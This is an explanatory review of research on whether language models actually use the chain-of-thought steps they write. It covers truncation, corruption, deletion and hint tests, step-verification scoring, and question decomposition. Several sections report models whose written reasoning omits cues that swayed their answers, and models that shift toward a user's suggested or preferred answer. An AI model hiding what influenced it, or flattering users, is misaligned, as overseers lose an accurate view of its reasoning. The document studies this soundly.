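On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen chain was right 29.2% of the time and the highest-scoring one 45.9%. Picking the chain with the most predictable wording, without checking its content, gave 40.5%, so most of the gain was possible without checking steps. Over all nine datasets, the full set of checks beat this simpler rule by only 1.43 points on average.

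The checks sometimes made results worse. In one task, the model had to track whether a coin was heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. The relevance check tended to give low scores to steps saying that someone had not flipped the coin, although the answer depends on those steps. Accuracy was 64.0% with the full set of checks and 72.8% with predictability alone. Human annotators' ratings of relevance and consistency agreed only weakly with the model's, although the annotators often disagreed with one another too.

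More encouragingly for layered prompts, the checks worked on unfinished solutions. Scoring only the first two steps was enough to beat a random choice on all nine datasets, so a system could reject a bad start before running the later layers.

Models tend to rate their own work highly, which is a known weakness of such checks. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *FACT-E*. They cut a chain of thought after some step and have the model write a second continuation from the same point, with a deliberate error. The model then picks the better continuation instead of giving a score. Since it wrote both, a bias toward its own style should not favour either.

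In the shop sum, the cut might come after "4 × 3 = 12". The original continues with 2 × 5 = 10 and a total of $22, while the faulty version might add 2 and 5 to get 7 and a total of $19. The system repeats this comparison with different cuts and kinds of error, and F is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the original. C measures the model's confidence, over several trials, that the chain leads to the right answer. The final score is R = F × C, so a chain with F = 0.6 and C = 0.9 scores 0.54. The system generates several chains per question and keeps the one with the highest score.

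Sun and colleagues define F, which they call "intra-chain faithfulness", by how logically the steps connect and whether their content is correct. F therefore mostly measures justification, and a high F doesn't show that the model used the steps.

The method seems to work as a test of soundness in the examples that Sun and colleagues give. In a problem about a right triangle, a correct solution scored 0.998, and one that took the wrong side for the hypotenuse scored 0. The score can also distinguish between two chains that reach the same correct answer. When the model was asked for 1 raised to an enormous power, one chain included the irrelevant fact that any number to the power of 0 is 1 and scored only 0.596.

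The effect on accuracy was smaller. Sun and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the full method beat a single chain of thought by about 2.9 points on average. But generating several chains and taking the most common answer also helps, even if nobody checks the steps. The full method beat that kind of vote by about 0.9 points on average. A version that used less compute, making only three cuts per chain, beat the vote by about 1.2. These results give little evidence that checking every step is worth the extra calls to the model.

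### Can a model catch its own errors?

The simplest check between layers is to have the model review what it has just written. Sun and colleagues tested a method of this kind, in which the model gets no outside information. Compared with a single chain of thought, it raised accuracy in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six. Qwen3-14B did slightly worse on all three benchmarks. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, had the two largest changes, gaining 8 points on common-sense questions and losing 4 on mathematics.

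Models may be better at spotting errors than repairing them. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* reports that, in preliminary work, asking the model to improve its own solution was unreliable. The paper's method instead has the model choose among fresh attempts. In a layered prompt, this would mean discarding a rejected step and generating a new one, which also keeps the error out of the context.

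Reasoning models often recheck their work, or self-reflect, without being asked. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to each of a set of questions on which it sometimes did this. For nearly half of the questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

Rechecking may still be useful, since a model may recheck mostly when an attempt is going badly, and those responses would have been less accurate anyway. Self-reflection is also hard to identify from the wording. In one response, the model wrote "check again" while trying one number after another until an equation worked. A better experiment would take the same partial solutions, let the model recheck half of them, and compare the results.

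## How can one test whether a written step was used?

To test whether a model used a step it wrote, researchers change some of the text in its context and see whether its answer changes. These tests are behavioural, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs.

Four tests are common. In the table, the model has answered the shop question by writing "4 × 3 = 12", "2 × 5 = 10" and "12 + 10 = 22". A positive result is evidence for faithfulness, and a negative result is evidence against it.

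| Test | What the researcher does | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the text off after "4 × 3 = 12" and asks for the total | The model no longer answers $22, so it needed to write more | It still answers $22, so it could do without the later steps |
| Corruption | Changes "12" to "14" | It answers $24, so it used the written number | It still answers $22, so the 14 did not affect the total |
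| Deletion | Removes "4 × 3 = 12" and keeps the rest | It no longer answers $22, so it needed that line | It still answers $22, so it could do without that line |
| Hint | Adds "A friend thinks the total is $26" to the question | It switches to $26 and its reasoning mentions the friend | It switches to $26 and its reasoning doesn't mention the friend |

These are the usual readings, and all of them can be wrong.

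### Truncation and corruption

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the first two tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a now-outdated chat assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and asked the assistant for an answer. In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant then wrote the rest of the chain from that point and answered.

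In one question, 30% of an invented people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model first multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the correct 24%, so the model had used the false number from its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues present this as an example of the model choosing the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change in the answer, even though the model had used the false number.

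The table shows four of the eight sets. Each of the two scores is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers could cut the text or insert a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it | Truncation score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
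| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues compared the answers a model gave with its full chain of thought and with none. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Gains in accuracy were a poor guide to how often the answer changed. On LogiQA, writing out the reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, yet it changed the answer more often than on any other set except AQuA.

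Larger models depended on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Larger models also changed their answers less often on addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, and easier sums produced fewer changes.

Later work also finds that difficulty matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that written steps constrain the answer more tightly as a model approaches the limit of its ability. The paper measures difficulty by how often the model itself gets a problem right, so it can't separate the effect of a harder problem from that of a weaker model.

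### What an unchanged answer can mean

A researcher can change the 12 to 14, delete everything after it and have the model write the rest. If the model answers $24, it almost certainly used the 14, because nothing in the question leads to $24. An answer of $19 would be weaker evidence, since the error may only have disrupted the model's reasoning. A test that predicts the exact wrong answer is therefore more informative than one that counts any change as a positive result, as many tests do.

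If the model still answers $22, there are at least three possible explanations.

- **The model bypassed the step.** It worked out the total from the prices and quantities in the question. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found almost total bypass on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On GSM8K, the model tended to rely on its text more for problems that needed longer calculations.
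- **The model repaired the step.** It read "4 × 3 = 14", recognised the mistake and used 12 instead. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models corrected the inserted error 27% of the time.
- **The step was redundant.** The model got the 12 from somewhere else in its text, perhaps from a later line such as "12 + 10 = 22". *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried four kinds of change to single steps, and in the vast majority of cases none had a meaningful effect. The paper's explanation is that the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

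A model that recovers from an error in a written step may have bypassed the step or repaired it. Only bypass is evidence that the step wasn't used, because a model has to read a step to repair it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) divides repairs into two kinds. If the model writes "Wait, 4 × 3 is 12" and carries on, its text describes what it did. If it continues with 12 without mentioning the error, its text leaves out a step that affected the answer. Researchers had generally taken any recovery from an error as a sign of unfaithfulness, which misjudges repairs of the first kind.

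A researcher can spot an open repair by reading the continuation and rule out redundancy by changing every copy of the 12. A silent repair is much harder to tell from a bypass because both produce the same text and the same $22.

### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used deletion on 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They removed one sentence at a time from a chain of thought, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer. They also tried showing it only one of the sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that yield the original answer when shown alone. They combine the two in one score:

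score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six sentences, of which two are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

For many models, removing a sentence from the written reasoning almost never changed the answer. It changed GPT-5.4's judgement of whether a film review was positive 0.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's answers to medical questions less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative.

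This doesn't follow, because a model can use every step and still get the lowest possible necessity score. Suppose a model solving the shop sum really did add its written 12 and 10. If we delete "4 × 3 = 12" or the second line, the last line still contains the 12, the 10 and the 22. If we delete the last line, the model can add the 12 and the 10 again. No single deletion changes the answer, so necessity is zero.

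If a model has two independent routes to an answer, removing a step from one leaves the other intact, and the answer doesn't change. Basu and Chakraborty recognise this problem of redundancy but think they can rule it out. They argue that if a model has k independent routes, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity of 0.1% would require an implausible thousand routes, when in fact two are enough.

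The high scores are doubtful too. o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had necessity of 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence of genuine reasoning. But its sufficiency on the film reviews was only 1.6%. The model could see the whole review and had two possible answers, so even guessing should have matched its original answer about half the time. It seems more likely that the software could not find an answer in most of the replies and counted these as changed answers.

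Misreading a model's answers can greatly change the measured necessity of its steps. On a task that involved sorting news articles by topic, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty fixed the software that read the answers.

Another complication with deleting a step is that the model may write it again if it continues writing afterwards. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Thought Branches* and measure a step's effect by having the model generate many alternative continuations.

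### Adding a hint

In a hint test, the researcher changes the question and lets the model write its own reasoning. Anthropic, following earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, describes the test as subtly giving a model a hint about the answer to an evaluation question. The researcher asks the question with and without the hint and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint probably caused those switches, so the researcher can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

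This test has an advantage over the other three because the researcher knows one of the real causes of the answer. If the reasoning omits that cause, it is at least incomplete. A mention is less informative, because the rest of the reasoning could still be unfaithful. If the model ignores the hint, as any current model probably would on the shop sum, the test doesn't show whether the model would disclose a hint it had used.

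A model can fail a hint test and still use its written steps. Suppose the friend's guess of $26 leads a model to misread the price of an apple, so that it writes "4 × 4 = 16" and then "16 + 10 = 26". The reasoning doesn't mention the friend, so it fails the hint test. But if the model added the written 16, a corruption test would show that it used the step. To find such cases, Zaman and Srivastava take chains that a hint test classed as unfaithful and replace each one entirely with three dots. If the answer changes, they count the chain as faithful by this second test.

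### The final answer line

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) describes a problem with corruption tests on finished chains. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 22". If a researcher corrupts the end of such a solution and the model gets the answer wrong, the model may have relied on the reasoning there, or it may just have copied the last line.

Garcia divided GSM8K solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping operations and changing numbers. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, then read the altered solution and gave an answer. He repeated the test after removing only the final answer line. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent on 100 questions with that line and 300 without it.

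| Corrupted part | With the final answer line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| First third | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Middle third | 97.0 | 89.7 |
| Last third | 21.0 | 92.0 |

With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third of the steps lowered the score by 76 points, which made the answer appear to depend almost entirely on those steps. Without the line, the same corruption lowered the score by 4 points, and corrupting the middle third had the largest effect.

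The second column also shows that these solutions are redundant. Given only the question, the model was right just 6% of the time, so it depended on the written solution. Yet corrupting any one third of the reasoning barely lowered its accuracy.

In another experiment, Garcia combined correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong final line. The same small model answered correctly 95% of the time with corrupted reasoning and a correct final line, but only 40% of the time with correct reasoning and a wrong final line. Qwen3-8B's results were similar, at 98.7% and 35.3%.

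In a larger run, when correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-3B repeated that answer 63% of the time, Mistral-7B 98%, and Qwen 2.5-7B 100%. The 100% figure counts answers with a stray minus sign as matches. Without them it falls to 30%, though the model never gave the correct answer. Among models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 repeated the wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%. Qwen 2.5-32B repeated it 1% of the time.

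The fall from 100% to 1% exaggerates the effect of size, because the 7B model was given a more strongly worded wrong line than the 32B one. With the same wording, the rates for Qwen 2.5 still fell steeply, from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. Garcia tested nothing larger, so we don't know whether other large models resist a wrong last line as well, but his results give little reason to expect the problem to be severe in them.

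The position of the wrong answer matters as well as its content. When Garcia put it in a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be why the model follows the wrong last line, since the same model without that tuning did so 90% of the time.

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption tests:

1. **Ask the question alone.** The model should do significantly better with the chain of thought than without it. Otherwise it may be ignoring the chain.
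2. **Record where the chain states the answer.** If it always does so in the same place, the researcher should repeat the test with that statement removed.
3. **Corrupt every part of the chain separately.** A test of the last part alone can't distinguish reliance on a calculation from reliance on the answer line.

The shop sum fails the first control because any recent model can get $22 from the question alone. An answer of $24 after corrupting the written step would still be informative, but $22 would not.

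The second control needs care because removing a line can disrupt the model in other ways. When Garcia replaced the line with a neutral sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 27.3% even with nothing corrupted. He therefore also looked at the 76 questions that the model got right in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third still lowered accuracy far more with the answer line (97.4 points) than without it (10.5 points).

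Garcia also suggests that his results overturn a conclusion reached with Lanham and colleagues' method. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Lanham and colleagues did not use GSM8K, and their assistant rewrote everything after the inserted mistake, including the conclusion, so it had no old answer line to copy. Their truncation test is more exposed to the problem because the assistant almost always stated its answer near the end, so cutting off the last sentences often removed the answer as well as some reasoning.

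### Writing steps and rereading them

A model can use its steps while writing a solution or when answering a question about a finished one. While writing the shop sum, it may use the 12 and the 10 to produce the 22. If someone asks for the total once the whole solution is in its context, it can copy the 22 without using the other numbers. Garcia's corruption tests concern this second situation.

To study the first, he let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, stopped it after each step and asked for an immediate answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step. A 7B model gave similar results. So on these problems, the models had usually not settled on the right answer before they began to reason.

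However, the same 3B model usually ignored its own steps when it reread them. Garcia took 147 correct solutions the model had written and gave each a wrong final line. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, about as often as it had with solutions written by others.

He concludes that the models compute step by step while writing and then rely on the stated answer while reading. The evidence doesn't fully support the first claim, because stopping a model early shows that it couldn't yet give the answer, but not which of the later written steps supplied it. The second claim is well supported for small models, and it means that a corruption test on a finished solution can label a step unused even though the model needed it to write the next one.

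Lanham and colleagues changed a step and had the model rewrite the text that follows it, which comes closer to testing whether the model uses its steps as it writes. But the model is still continuing from a sentence it might never have written. Macar and colleagues found that inserting such text had small and unstable effects on models' decisions compared with choosing among continuations the models had generated themselves.

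### Why no single test settles the matter

All these tests compare how a model behaves when given different texts. A researcher has to infer from this comparison what happened inside the model when it produced the original answer, but different processes can give the same results.

The corruption test can misjudge whether a model used a step, as two imaginary models show. The first always works out $22 from the question, then checks its written steps and adopts their result if it differs. Changing the written 12 to 14 makes it answer $24, so it passes the test, although it hadn't used the 12 to get its original answer. The second adds the numbers it has written unless it notices a mistake, in which case it recalculates from the question. If it notices that the 14 is wrong, it still answers $22 and fails the test, even though its original answer came from the written 12. The first model is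 plausible, because Cox and colleagues found that models often followed a faulty chain of thought on questions they could answer without one.

The tests also cover only part of faithfulness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* points out that such a test measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation that came before it. A model might multiply 4 by 3 internally, get 12, and then write "4 × 3 = 12". That line would accurately report the computation, but if the model never used it afterward, changing it would not change the answer.

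Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning, so they could not say how much weight each test deserved. They presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness. Measurements inside the network provide other evidence, but they also need interpretation.

In the 2023 experiments, the truncation and corruption tests ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order. But both tests give low scores whenever a model can answer from the question alone, so they could agree and still both be wrong about whether the model used its written steps.

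Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined more directly whether the tests agree in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three small models to write chains of thought that scored well on one test, then measured whether scores on the others rose too. The four tests were truncating the reasoning, corrupting it, replacing it with filler symbols, which should change the answer, and paraphrasing it, which should not. If all four measured one property, training for any of them should nearly always have improved scores on the rest. Training improved the score on another test in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. Chance alone would give about 36.

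Some of the tests seem to conflict, since training a model to react to inserted mistakes worsened its score on paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be sensitive to changes in its text may also make it sensitive to harmless rewording. They conclude that the tests share some signal but are not interchangeable. They also cite Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that such tests measure how consistent a model's outputs are with one another rather than faithfulness.

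Agreement between tests is most convincing when each test rules out an explanation that the others leave open. Suppose a model solves a problem harder than the shop sum when it writes out its steps, but fails when it must answer from the question alone. It also fails when filler replaces the steps, so the extra passes through the network don't explain its success. When we change a number in the steps and leave no answer line to copy, the answer shifts by exactly the predicted amount, and this holds for several different numbers. The first imaginary model could not produce this pattern, because it would have solved the problem without the steps. We could then be fairly confident that this model uses those numbers, though its steps might still omit another influence that nobody had thought to test.

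## Does splitting or justifying the steps make them more faithful?

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether factored decomposition makes a model's written reasoning more faithful. In this method, the model answers each sub-question without seeing the original question. The experiments used an Anthropic chat assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old.

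The method has three stages.

1. **Decomposition:** the model reads the question and lists sub-questions. One sub-question may refer to the answer to another.
2. **Sub-question answering:** software sends each sub-question that is ready to the model in a fresh context. The model then gets the answers back and updates its list, for example by putting an answer into a later sub-question. These two stages repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
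3. **Recomposition:** the model sees the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model asked when each band formed and got 1996 and 2004. In factored decomposition, it answered "When was the band The Shins formed?" in a context that didn't mention Paramore. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote the same sub-questions and answers one after another below the original question.

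Even factored decomposition doesn't force the model to use the sub-answers. The original question is in the context again when the model combines them, so it could ignore both dates and answer from memory.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions require several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. Every prompt in the table included the same 14 worked questions. The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. The other figures are percentages or percentage points.

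| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy lost when the answer to every worked example was A | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 (a gain) |

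The last two rows are variants of the hint test. Neither cue appeared in the reasoning the researchers read, so they took a drop in accuracy as a sign that the cue had influenced the model without being mentioned. They attributed the gain in the last row to noise.

### What the averages hide

Radhakrishnan and colleagues combine these measures into one faithfulness score. Factored decomposition ranks first, chain-of-thought decomposition second and plain chain of thought last. Factored decomposition did best on every measure, but chain-of-thought decomposition ranks second only because of the corruption test. It scored almost the same as plain chain of thought on truncation and was more susceptible to both cues. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 16.6 when the model saw worked examples and answered without reasoning.

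The researchers gave the measures equal weight because they had no view on which mattered more. A developer who worries mainly about hidden influences would rank chain-of-thought decomposition last.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The sub-question format seems to have made the model depend more on the text it wrote, but the user's suggestion was still in the context as it wrote. If the suggestion distorts a sub-answer, a model that relies on its sub-answers will carry the distortion into its final answer.

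In the shop sum, a friend's guess of $26 might lead the model to misread the price of an apple as $4. With factored decomposition, the model would receive only "How much do 4 apples at $3 each cost?", so the guess couldn't affect the reply. This probably explains why separate contexts reduced the loss from 29.1 points to 9.2. The remaining influence could have entered when the model chose its sub-questions, or at recomposition, where Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected the model might still ignore sub-answers that didn't fit its bias.

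So separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful by keeping an influence out, rather than by getting the model to disclose it. Separate contexts can also keep an influence out by accident. In another experiment, users described themselves and their opinions before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored those opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. The model tested disagreed in 4.7% of its answers with plain chain of thought and 14.7% with factored decomposition.

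Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as a clear gain in faithfulness. The model's reasoning had discussed what the user would want to hear, so the influence wasn't hidden. Factored decomposition probably reduced the influence only because the model's sub-questions didn't convey who the user was.

The same kind of failure also lowers accuracy. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% the model got from worked examples with no reasoning. On TruthfulQA, it beat that baseline by less than a percentage point. Nearly all its gain over the baseline came from HotpotQA (83.0% against 77.0%) and StrategyQA (83.0% against 79.0%), where the questions split naturally into parts.

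### Can the format explain the corruption result?

When a mistake was inserted into the reasoning, 28.7% of answers changed with chain-of-thought decomposition, compared with 9.6% with plain chain of thought. Copying an old answer line is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, as in Lanham and colleagues' test. Plain chains of thought are also more likely to end in a stated conclusion, while the decomposition about the two bands ends with the year Paramore formed. If the mistake fell in such a conclusion and the model copied it, more of the plain chain-of-thought answers would have changed, which would have narrowed the gap.

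A related problem could have widened the gap, though. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that the model often wrote a sub-question for each answer option to rule out the wrong ones. The reply to such a sub-question can come close to stating the final answer, so changing that reply from "yes" to "no" could change the model's choice with hardly any reasoning in between.

The format may also affect how often the model repairs a mistake. In ordinary prose, the model can write that something looks wrong and correct it, but a strict sequence of short questions and answers leaves less room for this. Some of the difference between 9.6% and 28.7% could come from fewer repairs, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

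Even with factored decomposition, the model seems to have used its steps only part of the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the corrupted samples and estimated that over two-thirds contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that holds for factored decomposition, a model that fully relied on its sub-answers would have changed at least 67% of its answers. The actual model changed 33.6%, so roughly half of the serious mistakes had no effect.

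### Would newer models behave the same way?

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication on newer models, and I don't expect the exact figures to carry over. In 2023, a wrong suggestion lowered the assistant's accuracy by 21.3 points when it reasoned in a chain of thought and by 16.6 points when it answered straight after the worked examples. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a similar test. The researchers put "I really like (X)" before a question, where X was a wrong option. On questions with objective answers, chain of thought made every model they tested less likely to choose X.

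Newer models may also be better at splitting questions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared decompositions by Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, with reference decompositions. The study didn't measure faithfulness, but its results suggest that models of this size can often split questions themselves, while weaker models do so less reliably. If so, factored decomposition might now reduce accuracy less than it did in 2023.

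The main reason to expect some benefit, in older and newer models alike, is that information missing from a context can't influence what a model writes there. Factored decomposition should therefore still keep a user's suggestion from influencing the sub-answers, provided the sub-questions don't repeat it.

### Asking the model to justify its steps

Factored decomposition takes several calls to the model, so asking for more careful reasoning would be simpler if it worked. Basu and Chakraborty tested two such prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to label 100 short film reviews positive or negative. They measured necessity, the share of reasoning sentences whose removal changes the answer.

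| Added instruction | Necessity with the standard prompt | Necessity with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Justify each step | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| List the indicators one by one | 11.9% | 20.6% |

The second prompt also lowered accuracy from 95% to 76%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that neither prompt made a model's decorative reasoning genuine, and they suggest training instead.

The 1.3-point gain from asking for justifications could easily be chance, because the standard prompt scored 14.1%, 11.9% and 10.8% in different runs.

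There is also little reason to think that justifying a step makes a model use it. Suppose the model expands "4 × 3 = 12" into "4 × 3 = 12, because there are four apples at $3 each". The step is easier for a reader to defend, but the model can still compute the total directly from the question.

The deletion test is also not well suited to finding an improvement here. A justification tends to repeat information from elsewhere in the text, which makes each sentence easier to do without. If a prompt made the model rely more on its reasoning as a whole but also made that reasoning more repetitive, necessity might not rise.

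Listing indicators raised necessity by more than the variation between runs, but the drop in accuracy suggests that the model may have become less certain of its answers, not more reliant on its steps. A list might contain some signs that a review is positive and others that it is negative, and a nearly undecided model can then change its answer when one item is removed. Checking whether necessity also rose on the reviews that the model still labelled correctly would help to distinguish between these explanations.

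Basu and Chakraborty's broader conclusion is hard to accept from one model and such an easy task. One review reads, in full, "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences about it, all pointing to a negative verdict. When the deletion test removed one, the model still saw the review and the remaining sentences, so no prompt could have made any single sentence necessary for the verdict. The 2023 experiments also count against the idea that prompting can't help, since the sub-question format made answers more sensitive to the written reasoning.

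*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) also suggests that a prompt can change how a model's reasoning reads without making the model use it. In pilot tests, the researchers' detector found more signs of manipulation in the reasoning text when the model was prompted as if someone would audit it. Yet on many question-answering items, the answer still barely depended on the reasoning. On some logic problems, it depended on the reasoning much more.

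### Do reasoning models use their steps more?

Basu and Chakraborty's case for training rests on a comparison of 16 models. The table shows necessity, in per cent, for seven of them.

| Model | Film reviews | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 28.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 | 91 |
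| o4-mini | 88 | 88 |

They call reinforcement learning for reasoning the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. OpenAI's o4-mini scored far above GPT-5.4, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored far above DeepSeek's much larger V3.2. A version of Grok-4 that reasons before answering scored only 1.4% on film reviews, which they attribute to a lack of reinforcement learning.

The comparison has a basic problem, which is that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a distilled model, so its score can't be credited directly to reinforcement learning.

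The highest scores are also hard to believe. The deletion test still gives the model the arithmetic problem, so a capable model that ignored the remaining sentences would solve the problem again, get the same answer and score close to zero. A necessity of 91% means that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B almost never reproduced its own answer to a school arithmetic problem, even when given most of a solution.

Its sufficiency is just as odd. Basu and Chakraborty give the model's combined score for necessity and sufficiency on arithmetic as 0.86. Since 0.86 ≈ 0.91 × (1 − 0.05), sufficiency must be about 5%, which means the model rarely gave its original answer when it saw the whole problem and one sentence of its solution. It should have given that answer much more often by ignoring the sentence.

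As with o4-mini's results on film reviews, the most likely explanation is that the software couldn't find an answer in many of the replies and recorded a change each time. A reasoning model might, for example, reach its output limit before it finishes reasoning.

The accuracy figures in Basu and Chakraborty's further results add to this suspicion. In eight combinations of model and task, necessity was below 7% and accuracy was between 81% and 94%, while in another eight, necessity was above 60% and accuracy was between 26% and 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a necessity of 64.6% on medical exam questions but answered only 41.6% of them correctly, while Claude Opus got 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is surely better at medicine than that. Some of the models that appear to depend most on their steps may be the ones whose replies the software misread most often.

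Basu and Chakraborty also don't say which text they split into sentences when a model hid its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't reveal o4-mini's full chain of thought. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* for this reason. Basu and Chakraborty presumably used the visible reply, which o4-mini writes after its hidden reasoning. Deleting a sentence from that reply can't show whether the model used its hidden steps.

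The low scores also need careful interpretation. On arithmetic, Kimi-K2.5 was 94 points more accurate with written reasoning than when asked for the answer alone, yet deleting a single sentence of that reasoning changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning reasoning that helps the model answer correctly without describing how it does so. But a model that did use its written steps could get the same results if those steps were redundant.

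Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* reports a much lower rate of unused reasoning than Basu and Chakraborty do, roughly a fifth of trials across eleven frontier models. The test introduces a targeted error into the reasoning, such as a wrong calculation or a swapped fact. It counts the reasoning as unused if the answer stays the same even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. A false statement is usually harder to make up for than a missing sentence, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. In some of the trials Saffarini counts as failures, the model could still have used the reasoning and corrected the error without saying so.

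### Does faithfulness cost accuracy?

In the 2023 experiments, factored decomposition was the most faithful method and the least accurate of the three that used written reasoning. It scored 4.2 points lower on accuracy than plain chain of thought. But that comparison is for questions with nothing misleading added to them.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 64.7% with plain chain of thought and 72.6% with factored decomposition. Suppose a share p of questions came with such a suggestion. The two methods would then be equally accurate when

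86.0 − 21.3p = 81.8 − 9.2p

which gives p ≈ 0.35. If more than about a third of questions contained a wrong suggestion, the more faithful method would also give more right answers. The threshold would be different for a current model, but the same reasoning would apply. Hiding the original question removes useful information as well as misleading cues, and the balance between them determines whether accuracy goes up or down.

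Comparisons between models can also make accuracy and faithfulness look opposed, but they don't imply that making a given model more faithful would make it less accurate. Basu and Chakraborty found an average necessity of 55% on school arithmetic for six small models, against less than 11% for most of the large ones. They suggest that a model needs its own steps less as it gets better at a task. That is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that models depend more on written reasoning when a problem is hard for them. If so, the difference reflects how each model's ability compares with the difficulty of the task.

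Findings in the wider literature are mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which more accurate models were less faithful and another in which larger models were generally more faithful. It attributes such contradictions to differences in models and evaluation methods.

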